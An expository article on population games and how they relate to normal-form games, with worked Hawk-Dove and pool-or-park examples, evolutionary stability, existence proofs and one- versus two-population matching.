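# Population games, cost functions and their relation to normal-form games

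## Normal-form games, mixed strategies and large populations

A population game is a model of choice among very many small, anonymous agents, in which what an agent gets from a strategy depends on how the whole population is divided among the strategies. Traffic is the usual example. A commuter's trip takes longer the more drivers pick the same road, whoever they are. Economists and biologists mostly write such models in terms of payoffs, which agents want to raise, while transport engineers and computer scientists mostly use costs, such as minutes of delay, which agents want to lower.

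Normal-form games are older and more familiar than population games. A normal-form game has a finite list of players, each of whom matters individually, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. When a large population plays a normal-form game in random pairs, the result is a population game. In *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, Sandholm (2015) calls games of this kind by far the most commonly studied population games. He also thinks it needlessly restrictive to study only these, since some applications, such as traffic congestion, need more general payoff functions.

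### Players, strategies and payoffs

John Nash's *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) defines a finite game in the way still used today. The game consists of n players, a finite set of pure strategies for each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns a real number to every combination of one pure strategy per player. The players choose independently, without communicating or forming coalitions. A pure strategy can be a long plan, which in poker would specify what to do with every hand after every possible sequence of bets. The normal form represents the whole game as one simultaneous choice of plans.

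A symmetric two-player game needs only one n × n payoff matrix A. Both players choose from the same strategies 1, …, n, and A_ij is either player's payoff from choosing i against an opponent who chooses j.

The Hawk-Dove game is the standard small example. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, set it up as a contest between two animals over something worth V to the winner. An animal can escalate (Hawk), fighting until it suffers an injury or its opponent retreats, or it can merely display (Dove) and retreat if the opponent escalates. An injury costs D. Two Hawks have equal chances of winning and of injury, so each expects (V − D)/2. A Hawk that meets a Dove takes V and leaves the Dove with 0. Two Doves settle the matter without a fight and each expects V/2. With V = 2 and D = 4 the payoffs are:

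| Payoff to the row player | Opponent plays Hawk | Opponent plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

### Mixed strategies and Nash equilibrium

A mixed strategy is a list of probabilities, one for each of a player's pure strategies, that sum to one. The set of all mixed strategies is a simplex, which is a line segment when there are two pure strategies, a triangle when there are three, and a tetrahedron when there are four. The corners of the simplex are the pure strategies. The expected payoff from a mixed strategy is the average of the payoffs from the pure strategies, weighted by their probabilities. In a symmetric game with matrix A, a player who uses the mixed strategy y against an opponent who uses x has expected payoff y·Ax.

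A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one per player, in which no player can earn more by changing strategy while the others keep theirs fixed. Nash derived an equivalent condition that is easier to check. Every pure strategy that a player uses with positive probability must be a best response to the others' strategies. This is because the expected payoff of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the payoffs of its pure strategies, which cannot equal the maximum if it puts weight on any payoff below the maximum.

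In Hawk-Dove, against an opponent who plays Hawk with probability p, Hawk earns −p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 3p and Dove earns 1 − p. A player who mixes must be indifferent between the two, so 2 − 3p = 1 − p, which gives p = 1/2. If both players play Hawk with probability 1/2, neither can gain by changing strategy, and each expects a payoff of 1/2. Each would get 1 if both played Dove, but that is not an equilibrium because either player could get 2 by switching to Hawk.

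The game also has two pure equilibria. In one, player 1 plays Hawk and player 2 plays Dove. Player 1 gets 2 and would get 1 from Dove, while player 2 gets 0 and would get −1 from Hawk, so neither gains by switching. The other equilibrium reverses the roles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) states that Hawk-Dove has no Nash equilibria in pure strategies, which is true only of symmetric equilibria, where both players use the same strategy. The mistake is easy to make in biology, because both contestants often come from a single population, and a (Hawk, Dove) pair then has no obvious meaning unless the animals can tell which role they are in.

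Every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may mix. Nash's 1951 proof uses a rule for adjusting mixed strategies. Each pure strategy's gain is the amount by which it would earn more than the player's present mixture, or zero if it would earn less. The rule adds these gains to the present probabilities and rescales each player's probabilities to sum to one. It maps combinations of mixed strategies continuously to other such combinations, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one combination unchanged. Every gain is zero at that combination, which is therefore an equilibrium. This is because each player's mixture includes some pure strategy that earns no more than the mixture as a whole. That strategy's gain is zero, so rescaling would reduce its probability if any of the player's other strategies had a positive gain.

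The same argument shows that a symmetric game always has a symmetric equilibrium, since the rule maps symmetric combinations to symmetric ones. Symmetric equilibria are the relevant ones for a population whose members all face the same matrix.

### What the payoff numbers mean

The −1 in the Hawk-Dove table is an amount of utility, not money. Nash remarked that payoffs should be in "utility units", the scale that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced. On this scale, a person prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected number. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as in Celsius temperature, so adding a constant to every number, or multiplying them all by the same positive factor, doesn't change any preference between gambles. Nash made this invariance an axiom of his theory of bargaining, as Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues recount in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*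 (1994).

Multiplying the Hawk-Dove matrix by ten and adding three gives rows (−7, 23) and (3, 13) and leaves the mixed equilibrium at one half. But a change that preserves only the order of the outcomes can move the equilibrium. Raising the 2 to a 3 keeps the ranking of the four outcomes the same, yet the indifference condition becomes 3 − 4p = 1 − p and the equilibrium moves to two-thirds Hawk. Ratios between payoff differences are therefore meaningful, while absolute payoff levels are not. Each player's payoffs also have a separate scale, so adding one player's payoff to another's requires a further assumption, which equilibrium analysis does not need.

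In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Maynard Smith (1974) pointed out that it is hard to put a financial reward and the risk of death on one numerical scale for human players. Biologists avoid this difficulty for animals by using each outcome's effect on reproductive success as the scale. Maynard Smith and Parker define a payoff as a change in the expected number of offspring, and only the difference between two strategies' payoffs against the same opponent matters.

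As Maynard Smith explained, the value V of winning a piece of food is the energy the loser must spend to find another item like it, not the energy in the food. In one of his models, a contest of endurance, contestants at equilibrium gain nothing on average from competing. Anyone who took V for the energy in the food would therefore conclude that the animals use up all the energy in their food by fighting over it.

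### One player who randomises, or many who do not

A half-Hawk, half-Dove strategy can describe one animal that picks at random each time. It can equally describe a population in which half the animals always play Hawk and half always play Dove. An opponent drawn at random from that population plays Hawk with probability one half, so the payoffs are the same on either reading. (Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, work with yet another reading, on which the probabilities are other players' beliefs about what a player will do.)

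The population interpretation goes back to Nash's 1950 Princeton thesis, though hardly anyone knew this for decades. The thesis offers two interpretations of equilibrium. In one, rational players know the full structure of the game and play it once. In the other, which Nash called the "mass action" interpretation, each position in the game has a whole population of participants, and each play brings together one randomly selected member of each population. The participants need not know the game's structure or be good at complicated reasoning, but they accumulate experience of how well each pure strategy does.

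Because participants in different positions do not collaborate, the probability of any combination of strategies is the product of their frequencies in the separate populations, exactly as if n players were mixing independently. Participants learn the average payoff to each strategy from experience and then use only the best ones. Nash's test for equilibrium is that only the best strategies are used, so the population frequencies form an equilibrium.

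Harold Kuhn, who chaired the seminar, noted that neither interpretation appears in anything else Nash published. I think most readers would agree that the weak step is the assumption that experience leads people to the best strategies, and Kuhn and colleagues include an analysis by Weibull that shows how it can fail. If people only copy strategies already in use, a population of all Doves stays that way because it has no Hawk to copy.

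This reading also requires large populations. *Finite-Population "Mass-Action" and Evolutionary Stability* (2011) proves that some mixed equilibria have no counterpart in a finite population. For example, suppose a player gets 1 for matching the opponent's choice between A and B and 0 otherwise. Both players mixing half and half is an equilibrium. Now suppose N people play this game against randomly chosen others, with k of them on A. An A-player faces k − 1 others on A and N − k on B, so she stays with A only if k − 1 is at least N − k. A B-player stays with B only if N − k − 1 is at least k. Both conditions cannot hold at once, so no mixed population is at rest. This happens because players do not face themselves, so each meets slightly fewer people making her own choice. The effect vanishes with infinitely many people. In Hawk-Dove it instead favors staying, so splits close to half and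 half are at rest in finite populations too.

### The 1973 definition of evolutionary stability

Biologists arrived at the population interpretation independently. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) wanted to explain why animals of the same species so rarely fight to the death. Many male snakes, for example, wrestle without using their fangs, and bucks do not strike an opponent that has turned its flank. The accepted answer was that restraint is good for the species. Maynard Smith and Price doubted that selection between groups was strong enough to explain it, and asked whether restraint could benefit the individual. Maynard Smith credited Price with the idea, adding that he was "better at having ideas than at publishing them" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory*).

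"The Logic of Animal Conflict" (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) reports 2,000 simulated contests for each of the fifteen pairings of five strategies, with +60 for winning and −100 for serious injury. "Hawk" always fought dangerously. "Mouse" never did, and fled from any opponent that did. "Retaliator" fought dangerously only in response to a dangerous attack. In a population made up almost entirely of Hawks, a strategy spreads if it does better against Hawk than Hawk does. Hawk averaged −19.5 against Hawk and Mouse averaged 19.5, so Mouse would increase and the Hawk population would not be stable.

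Their exact definition has two parts. Write E_J(I) for the expected payoff to strategy I against an opponent who plays J. Then I is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) if, for every other strategy J, one of these holds:

- E_I(I) > E_I(J), so that I does better against I than J does; or
- E_I(I) = E_I(J) and E_J(I) > E_J(J), so that J ties against I but I does better against J than J does against itself.

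Maynard Smith showed a year later that the tie-break comes from considering a mixed population, in which a small fraction ε plays the mutant strategy J and the rest play I. The advantage of I over J is then (1 − ε)[E_I(I) − E_I(J)] + ε[E_J(I) − E_J(J)]. When ε is small enough, the first bracket determines the sign unless it is zero, in which case the sign depends on how the two strategies do against the mutant. For a matrix game with resident strategy x and mutant strategy y, the conditions are that either x·Ax > y·Ax, or x·Ax = y·Ax and x·Ay > y·Ay. Every ESS is therefore a Nash equilibrium strategy, but the converse does not hold.

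In Hawk-Dove, every strategy earns 1/2 against the half-and-half strategy, so whether that strategy is an ESS depends on the tie-break condition. Against a mutant that plays Hawk with probability q, the resident earns 3/2 − 2q, while the mutant earns 1 − 2q² against its own kind. The difference is 2(q − 1/2)², which is positive for every q other than 1/2, so the mixed strategy is an ESS. Neither pure strategy is an ESS, because Dove earns more than Hawk against Hawk (0 versus −1) and Hawk earns more than Dove against Dove (2 versus 1).

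Maynard Smith and Price's main example, Retaliator, does not quite meet the formal definition of an ESS. They called it an ESS because no other strategy did better against it, though Mouse did equally well. In such a tie, the definition requires Retaliator to do strictly better against Mouse than Mouse does against itself, but their table gives 29.0 for both. Mouse could therefore drift upwards in a population of Retaliators without selection opposing it. They were in effect using their looser verbal definition, which requires only that no mutant does better.

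An ESS need not exist. A game with two pure strategies always has one unless both strategies earn the same against every opponent, but rock-paper-scissors has none. Its only equilibrium is to play each move with probability one third, and a mutant that always plays rock earns the same as this mixture, both against the mixture and against the mutant.

Maynard Smith and Price allowed that a stable mix could be either a population of different fixed types or individuals who vary from contest to contest. Both forms have the same equilibrium, but it may be stable in one and not in the other. Maynard Smith and Parker warned that if animals can inherit only pure strategies, and the mix contains more than two of them, the ESS conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for stability, though they remain a good indicator. They also showed that if contestants can recognise a difference between them,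 such as who found the territory, the half-and-half mixture stops being stable and the population settles on a convention, either "escalate if owner, retreat if intruder" or its reverse. These conventions correspond to the two pure equilibria of the matrix, with the players identified as owner and intruder. In the example above, an animal that is owner half the time averages 1 under the convention, against 1/2 under the mixture.

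Josef Hofbauer and colleagues proved in 1979 that the two-part definition is equivalent to a single condition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls local superiority. The condition is that x earns more against every nearby strategy y than y earns against itself, or x·Ay > y·Ay. Here x and y can also describe the shares of a population that use each strategy, and payoffs that don't come from a matrix can replace Ay.

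## What a population game is

### States and payoffs

A population game describes the population by a vector of shares, as in the Hawk-Dove example, but payoffs can be any continuous function of those shares rather than being given by a matrix. In the one-population case, agents with a total mass of 1 choose among pure strategies 1, …, n. The population state x = (x_1, …, x_n) records the share using each strategy, and the set X of possible states is the simplex. The payoff function F assigns to each state x a vector F(x) = (F_1(x), …, F_n(x)), where F_i(x) is the payoff to an agent using strategy i in state x. Sandholm treats the game and F as the same thing.

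For example, suppose the families of a town spend Saturday either at the swimming pool (strategy 1) or in the park (strategy 2), and crowds spoil both, the pool more than the park. Let the payoffs be F_1(x) = 10 − 8x_1 and F_2(x) = 6 − 2x_2. When 80% of families are at the pool, each of them gets 3.6, and each family in the park gets 5.6. When nobody is at the pool, it still has a payoff of 10, which the families in the park need to know to decide whether to move.

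*Payoff Dynamics Model and Evolutionary Dynamics Model* (Park, Martins and Shamma, 2019), a tutorial for engineers, uses the same definition. It calls such a game "memoryless" because payoffs at any moment depend only on the state at that moment. A game in which families judge the pool by how crowded it was last month is not memoryless, and the tutorial develops a wider class of models for such lags.

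A society can also contain several populations, each with its own strategies and mass. The state of population p lists the mass of its members playing each strategy, so the entries sum to the population's mass, m_p. The social state concatenates these lists, and the payoff to each strategy in each population can depend on the whole social state. The masses matter because how crowded the pool is depends on the number of people who go, not on the fraction of each group that goes.

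### Equilibrium as one condition

A state x is a Nash equilibrium if no agent gains by switching alone. One agent has no mass, so her switch does not change x, and she only has to compare payoffs at x. So x is an equilibrium if, whenever x_i > 0, F_i(x) ≥ F_j(x) for every strategy j. This means that every strategy in use has the same payoff, and no unused strategy has a higher one. In the town, the pool and the park have equal payoffs when 10 − 8x_1 = 6 − 2x_2, which gives x_1 = 0.6 and a payoff of 5.2 for both.

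With several populations, agents compare only the strategies open to their own population. Suppose visitors with a mass of 0.5 join the local families, whose mass is 1, and the pool charges visitors a fee worth 3. Let u be the total mass at the pool and v the total mass in the park. The pool gives a payoff of 10 − 8u before the fee, and the park gives 6 − 2v. At equilibrium, u = 0.7 and v = 0.8. The locals split 0.7 to 0.3 between the pool and the park and get 4.4 in either place, while all the visitors go to the park because the pool would give them only 1.4.

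A single inequality expresses all these comparisons. A state x is an equilibrium exactly when

(y − x)·F(x) ≤ 0 for every state y in X.

The left side is the sum of (y_i − x_i)F_i(x) over all strategies. It is the change in total payoff if the population moved from x to y while each strategy's payoff stayed at its value at x.

To prove the equivalence for one population, let M be the highest payoff at x. If every strategy in use earns M, then x·F(x) = M. For any other state y, y·F(x) is a weighted average of payoffs that are at most M, so y·F(x) ≤ M and the inequality holds. For the converse, suppose that some strategy i in use earns less than strategy j. Moving a mass ε from i to j, with 0 < ε ≤ x_i, gives a state y for which (y − x)·F(x) = ε(F_j(x) − F_i(x)) > 0, so the inequality fails. With several populations, the first half of the proof applies to each population, and adding the resulting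 inequalities completes it. The second half uses a y that differs from x in only one population.

Mathematicians call a condition of this form a variational inequality. The inequality reverses when it is written with costs instead of payoffs. Geometrically, it means that at an equilibrium the payoff vector makes a right or obtuse angle with every direction in which the state can move. *Population Games and Evolutionary Dynamics* (Sandholm, 2009) uses this fact to find equilibria from drawings.

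The inequality holds payoffs fixed at F(x), so it does not test whether the population as a whole could do better. If only 40% of families went to the pool, the average payoff in the town would be 5.6 instead of 5.2. But that state is not an equilibrium, because the pool would be worth 6.8 and the park 4.8, so families would switch from the park to the pool.

Adding the same number to every strategy's payoff does not affect the inequality, even if the number varies with the state, because the entries of y − x sum to zero. For example, if noise from the pool grew with x_1 and bothered everyone in town equally, wherever they were, it would lower everyone's payoff without changing the equilibrium.

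### Existence

Every population game has at least one Nash equilibrium. Sandholm derives this from Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The theorem concerns maps that assign to each point of a closed, bounded, convex set a nonempty convex subset of that set. If the graph of such a map is closed, then some point belongs to the subset assigned to it.

Here the map takes a state x to B(x), the set of states that use only strategies with the highest payoff at x. B(x) is nonempty because one of finitely many payoffs must be highest. It is convex because a blend of two states in B(x) also uses only these strategies. Because F is continuous, a strategy that is best at every state in a sequence approaching x is also best at x, so the graph of B is closed. A state x in B(x) uses only strategies that are best at x, so it is an equilibrium. The proof also works with Nash's 1951 adjustment rule and Brouwer's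 theorem, with F_i(x) in place of the expected payoff from a matrix.

No agent has to randomise at such an equilibrium, whereas in a finite game some players may have to. Sandholm suggests that this may be one of the simplifications von Neumann and Morgenstern hoped for in 1944, when they wondered whether very large numbers of participants would make games easier to analyse.

The existence of an equilibrium does not imply that a population will reach one. In some classes of games, including congestion games, elementary arguments are enough to prove that an equilibrium exists, and many plausible adjustment processes lead to one. Sandholm thinks assuming equilibrium play is least convincing in games where the existence proof needs the full fixed-point theorem.

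### What the definition assumes

Sandholm lists five traits of the situations that population games model: there are many agents, each agent is small, agents interact anonymously, the number of populations is finite, and payoffs vary continuously. Each trait simplifies the model but fails to hold in some familiar case.

A continuum of agents is a reasonable approximation when the population is large. With N agents, the share choosing each strategy can only be a multiple of 1/N, but in a continuum it varies smoothly, so analysts can use calculus. The approximation is unsuitable for three supermarkets choosing where to build, because if one changes its location, a third of the population shifts. Even for large N the continuum is an idealisation, and Iijima and Oyama (2025) want a formal guarantee that its predictions are limits of what finite models predict. This is worth checking because the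 half-and-half equilibrium of the matching game in the previous section exists in the continuum but in no finite population.

Negligible agents take payoffs as given, which is why the equilibrium condition compares F_i and F_j at the same state. A small wheat farmer can reasonably ignore her effect on the price of wheat, but a company that grows half the crop cannot, because selling less raises the price of everything it still sells. If one youth club brought all the visitors to both places in the town and wanted the highest average payoff for them, it would send 40% to the pool, not 60%, because it would count the crowding its members cause one another. Sandholm adds that the continuum model is also appropriate if agents have some influence but ignore it when they choose.

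Anonymity makes a game much shorter to describe. A normal-form game with 1,000 players and two strategies each has 2^1000 strategy profiles, a number with 302 digits. If the players are identical and only the number choosing each strategy matters, there are 1,001 cases. Sandholm describes this as a shift from asking who chose a strategy to asking how many did. But people often care who chose it. For example, someone choosing a messaging app wants the one her friends use, which can differ between two states with the same share of people on each app. Sorting people into several populations helps when payoffs depend on how many members of a group, such as locals or visitors, choose a strategy, but not when they depend on what one particular friend chooses.

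The assumption of few types, meaning finitely many populations, each with a single payoff function, keeps the state to a finite list of numbers. If commuters value their time differently and choose between a toll road and a slower free one, the share on each road does not determine what happens next. When half of them are on the toll road, nobody may want to switch if these are the half who value time most, but many will if they are a random half.

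Zusai notes that most models assume identical agents, and that two exceptions, by Blonski (1999) and Ely and Sandholm (2005), rely on cases where the change in the aggregate shares depends only on those shares. *Evolutionary dynamics in heterogeneous populations* (2018) drops this restriction and allows a continuum of types with different payoffs and decision rules. The state must then record what every type is doing, so it has infinitely many dimensions.

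Continuity rules out sudden jumps in payoffs, and without it an equilibrium may not exist. Suppose a club is worth 1 to each member while less than half the population belongs and −1 once half or more belong, and staying out is worth 0. When membership is below half, outsiders want to join, and when it is half or above, members want to leave, so there is no equilibrium. Replacing the jump with a steep straight line, falling from 1 to −1 as membership rises from 49% to 50%, creates an equilibrium at 49.5%. I'd guess this is the least restrictive of the five assumptions for most applications, since a steep continuous function can approximate a jump, though some real rules, such as majority voting, have exact thresholds.

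### Other definitions of the term

The term "population game" has several meanings, which *Potential in Population Games* (Milchtaich, 2024) compares. In his 1982 book, Maynard Smith used it loosely for games in which payoffs depend on what other members of the population are doing. In practice he dealt with random pairwise contests and "playing the field", where an individual's payoff depends on some average property of the population or a section of it.

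Bomze and Pötscher (1989) gave a more precise definition, in which an individual's payoff depends on her own strategy and on the population's mean strategy. They also considered payoffs that depend on the distribution of strategies. Hammerstein and Selten (1994) let strategies be points of any closed, bounded, convex set in ordinary finite-dimensional space, but restricted the population to at most two strategies, with frequencies p and 1 − p, which is enough for asking whether a mutant can invade a uniform population.

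Sandholm's definitions require finitely many pure strategies and continuous payoffs. His 2001 version covers several populations of identical agents, and his 2015 version covers one.

Milchtaich's own definition is much broader. A population game is any function g(x, y) where x and y belong to the same convex set. In the basic reading, x is one individual's strategy and y is the population's. An equilibrium is a y such that g(y, y) ≥ g(x, y) for every x. Sandholm's one-population games are the special case g(x, y) = x·F(y), where F is continuous and the convex set is the simplex. The equilibrium condition then becomes the variational inequality above, with x and y exchanged. The published version, *Potential in population games* (*Economic Theory*, 2026), keeps this definition.

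The broad definition covers agents who choose from a continuous range, such as a price or a departure time, and it can even represent games with finitely many players. But it guarantees less because it does not require continuity. The club with no equilibrium is therefore a population game in Milchtaich's sense but not in Sandholm's.

### Mixed populations and uniform ones that randomise

An equilibrium with 60% at the pool, like the half-Hawk, half-Dove strategy, can describe either a population in which 60% of families always go to the pool or one in which every family goes with probability 60%. Biologists call the first population polymorphic and the second monomorphic. An observer could tell them apart by following the same families for several weeks. In Sandholm's model, which is of the first kind, agents use pure strategies and randomise, if at all, only when they reconsider their choice.

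The two are equivalent in a continuum but not in a finite population, where independent random choices do not cancel out exactly. If 100 families each go to the pool with probability 0.6, the share there has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points from week to week, and a change of that size moves the payoff at the pool by about 0.4. If 60 families always go to the pool and 40 always go to the park, the share does not vary.

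The two readings also differ if payoffs are not linear in an individual's own strategy, which Milchtaich's definition allows. Suppose a tree of height x in a forest with mean height y gains light in proportion to x − y and loses x²/2 by growing its trunk, so that g(x, y) = x − y − x²/2. The best height is 1 whatever the others do, so y = 1 is an equilibrium, and in a uniform forest of that height each tree gets −1/2. Now suppose half the trees have height 0 and half have height 2. The mean height is still 1, so y = 1 still satisfies the equilibrium inequality, but every tree gets −1 and would do better at height 1.

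Milchtaich reads the condition in two ways. For a uniform population, it means that no individual gains by using a different strategy. For a mixed population, it means that almost everyone is using a best response, but this reading requires g to be linear in its first argument. Sandholm's games always meet this requirement because expected payoffs from randomising over pure strategies are linear in this sense.

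### Neighbouring kinds of game

Several other models of large or anonymous groups resemble population games.

| Model | Players | Can one player affect the others' payoffs? | What payoffs depend on, besides a player's own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population game | A continuum, in finitely many groups of identical agents | No | The mass on each strategy in each group |
| Schmeidler's nonatomic game | A continuum, each with their own payoff function | No | Everyone's choices, or only the average choice |
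| Finite anonymous game | A finite number | Yes | How many others use each strategy |
| Aggregative game | Usually a finite number | Yes | A sum, or similar summary, of all players' strategies |
| Mean field game | Usually a continuum | No | How the population is distributed over conditions such as location or wealth, often over time |

David Schmeidler introduced nonatomic games in *Equilibrium Points of Nonatomic Games* (1973). His examples include elections, small buyers and drivers. The players form an interval, and each has a personal payoff function that can depend on exactly who does what. Under suitable continuity conditions such a game has an equilibrium, but players may have to randomise. If payoffs depend only on the average of everyone's choices, there is also an equilibrium in which almost every player uses a pure strategy. Schmeidler showed that some games without this property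 have no pure equilibrium.

Nash's theorem for finite games follows from Schmeidler's result. The proof replaces each of the n players with an interval of negligible players, whose average choice represents that player's mixed strategy. This construction is close to Nash's mass-action interpretation, in which a whole population occupies each position of the game.

A population game in Sandholm's sense is a nonatomic game with few types and anonymous payoffs. Sandholm distinguishes the two literatures by this limited diversity and by the role of dynamics, since research on population games is largely about how behaviour changes away from equilibrium. A state in Schmeidler's model assigns a choice to every point of an interval, which is much harder to follow over time than a short list of population shares.

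Finite anonymous games satisfy anonymity but not negligibility. Ten drivers choosing between two roads play such a game if each driver's delay depends only on how many others take the same road. A driver who switches changes the delay on both roads, so she has to compare the current state with the one her switch would create. Each player can also have her own payoff function.

In an aggregative game, a concept Reinhard Selten proposed in 1970, payoffs depend on a player's own strategy and on a summary of everyone's strategies. Competition between a few producers is the standard case, since each firm's profit depends on its own output and, through the price, on total output. Some population games also have this structure. In one of Sandholm's examples, people choose how hard to search for trading partners, and payoffs depend on their own effort and on total effort. Any given level of effort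 therefore earns the same payoff whether everyone makes effort 2 or half the population makes effort 1 and the other half effort 3. In most population games, payoffs depend on the full vector of shares.

In a mean field game, each agent also has a condition that changes over time, such as her location or savings, and her strategy is a rule for controlling it. Park and colleagues compare population games with "first order" mean field games, the type they consider most similar to their own framework. In these, the designer solves an optimisation problem in advance and gives every agent in a class the resulting rule to follow from then on. In a population game, agents keep revising their choices by rules of thumb and may need to know very little about the population. For interfering mobile phones, the designer of a mean field game computes an optimal policy for adjusting transmission power,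 whereas in a population game each phone switches between high and low power as payoffs change. The population-game rules are easier to implement, but the mean field policies are optimal for the given cost.

Recent work has begun to combine the two models. *Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous-time Finite-state Mean Field Games* (2025) adds an evolutionary process to games in which agents move between a finite number of states. It shows that the standard solution concepts for these games have no evolutionary interpretation and proposes a new concept that has one, the mixed stationary Nash equilibrium.

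## How a normal-form game becomes a population game

Turning a normal-form game into a population game requires specifying who meets whom. Game theorists do this in two ways, both called random matching. Either all agents belong to one population and meet each other, or each player position has its own population, so that buyers, for example, meet only sellers. The two constructions give different population games even when the payoff matrix is the same.

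### One population that meets itself

Take a symmetric two-player game with payoff matrix A, and a population whose members meet in random pairs to play it. An agent who uses strategy i meets a user of strategy j with probability x_j and then gets A_ij. Her expected payoff is

F_i(x) = A_i1 x_1 + … + A_in x_n,

or F(x) = Ax for all strategies together. In the Hawk-Dove game with V = 2 and D = 4, this gives F_H(x) = 2x_D − x_H and F_D(x) = x_D.

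Sandholm notes that the same formula holds if each agent plays once against every possible opponent. A Hawk then gets exactly F_H, whereas with random pairs she gets either −1 or 2 each time and only her long-run average equals F_H. Playing everyone also avoids a technical problem with random matching. The ordinary law of large numbers concerns a sequence of independent draws and does not carry over directly to a continuum of agents who all draw opponents at once, so mathematicians have had to construct suitable matching processes.

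A state x is an equilibrium of this game when (y − x)·Ax ≤ 0 for every state y. This is equivalent to y·Ax ≤ x·Ax, which means that x is a best response to itself in the two-player game. The equilibria of the population game are therefore exactly the symmetric equilibria of the two-player game.

Conversely, every payoff function that is linear in the shares comes from some matrix. In the town where families choose between the pool and the park, F_1(x) = 10 − 8x_1 and F_2(x) = 6 − 2x_2. Because the shares sum to one, these equal 2x_1 + 10x_2 and 6x_1 + 4x_2, so the matrix has rows (2, 10) and (6, 4). The payoffs and the equilibrium, with 60% of families at the pool, are the same as if families met in pairs to play this game, although they do not.

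When agents are matched to play a symmetric game with N players, each meets N − 1 others at random. Milchtaich shows that the population's equilibria are again the symmetric equilibrium strategies of the N-player game. With three players, payoffs are quadratic in the shares, because the probability of meeting a particular pair of strategies is the product of two shares.

### One population for each player position

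The other construction follows Nash's mass-action interpretation. Each position in an N-player game has a population of mass 1, and every match brings together one agent from each. Sandholm (2009), in *Large Population Potential Games*, writes the payoff to strategy i in population p as

F^p_i(x) = Σ U^p(i, s_−p) · Π x^r_{s_r}.

Here U^p is player p's payoff function in the normal-form game, and s_−p is a combination of strategies for the other players. The product multiplies the shares of the other populations r that use those strategies, which gives the probability of meeting that combination. The sum is over all such combinations. With two players, the formula reduces to F^1(x) = Ax^2 and F^2(x) = Bx^1, where A and B are the two players' payoff matrices, each with that player's own strategies as rows.

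Suppose a meeting needs one person from each of three departments, and attending is worth 1 to each of them if all three come and 0 otherwise. If 50% of department 2 and 40% of department 3 attend, then attending is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to a member of department 1. This payoff doubles if attendance doubles in one of the other departments and quadruples if it doubles in both. Such payoffs are multilinear, meaning they are linear in the state of each other population when the remaining populations stay fixed.

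Nash observed that the population frequencies form an equilibrium of the normal-form game if only the best strategies are in use. The converse also holds, so the normal-form game and the population game have the same equilibria, symmetric or not.

An agent's own population does not appear in the formula. A buyer never meets another buyer, so the other buyers' choices do not affect her payoffs as long as the sellers' behaviour stays the same. This independence and multilinearity together distinguish normal-form games from other population games. Given any population game with masses of 1 and both properties, one can recover the normal-form game by setting U^p(s) equal to the payoff at the corner s of the state space, where each population uses a single strategy. This works because the corner values of a multilinear function determine it everywhere.

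The town with both locals and visitors fails this test. A visitor's payoff at the pool falls as more visitors go there, so it depends on the choices of her own population, and no two-player game between a local and a visitor can generate these payoffs.

In *A general theory of equilibrium behavior*, Avramopoulos (2013) defines a population game as a pair (X, c), where X has one simplex for each player position and c is a function, normally continuous, that gives the cost of each strategy at each state. Agents want low costs, so c corresponds to −F. Normal-form games are the special case in which c has the two properties above.

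Terminology can obscure the difference between the two constructions. *Evolutionary Games and the Replicator Dynamics* uses a symmetric game to model a single population and treats "asymmetric" and "multipopulation" as synonyms. *Symmetric Decomposition of Asymmetric Games* explains that the one-population model requires a symmetric game. But two populations can also play a symmetric game against each other, so symmetry alone does not determine whether players meet opponents from their own population or from another.

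Some researchers who use these constructions have no particular interest in large populations. According to Sandholm, they hope to learn which equilibrium will emerge in a normal-form game that has several. In Hawk-Dove, the equilibrium that emerges depends on the construction.

### Hawk-Dove with one population and with two

Hawk's advantage over Dove is 1 − 2p if a share p of an agent's potential opponents play Hawk.

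With one population, p is the share h of Hawks. The only equilibrium is h = 1/2, because Hawk does better than Dove when h is below 1/2 and worse when h is above 1/2. The two pure equilibria of the matrix game, in which one player plays Hawk and the other Dove, have no counterpart here. A population of half permanent Hawks and half permanent Doves does not reproduce them, because a quarter of its matches pair two Hawks and another quarter pair two Doves.

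With two populations, let h_1 and h_2 be their shares of Hawks. Hawk's advantage is 1 − 2h_2 in population 1 and 1 − 2h_1 in population 2. The even mixture in both populations is still an equilibrium, and so are the two pure states in which one population is all Hawk and the other all Dove.

| | One population | Two populations |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk's advantage over Dove | 1 − 2h | 1 − 2h_2 in population 1, 1 − 2h_1 in population 2 |
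| Equilibria | h = 1/2 | (h_1, h_2) = (1/2, 1/2), (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Stable under the replicator dynamic | h = 1/2 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Payoffs at a stable equilibrium | 1/2 for everyone | 2 for Hawks, 0 for Doves |

Under the replicator dynamic, the growth rate of a strategy's share equals its payoff minus the population's average payoff. *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, 2011) gives the equations for one and two populations. With one population, the share of Hawks, h, changes at the rate h(1 − h)(1 − 2h). With two, the share of Hawks in the first population, h_1, changes at the rate h_1(1 − h_1)(1 − 2h_2), and h_2 follows the same equation with the subscripts exchanged.

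The reversal happens because extra Hawks make Hawk less profitable in the population they play against. A single population plays against itself, so an excess of Hawks shrinks. With two populations, an excess of Hawks in population 1 makes Hawk less profitable in population 2. As population 2 shifts toward Dove, Hawk becomes more profitable in population 1, and the excess there grows.

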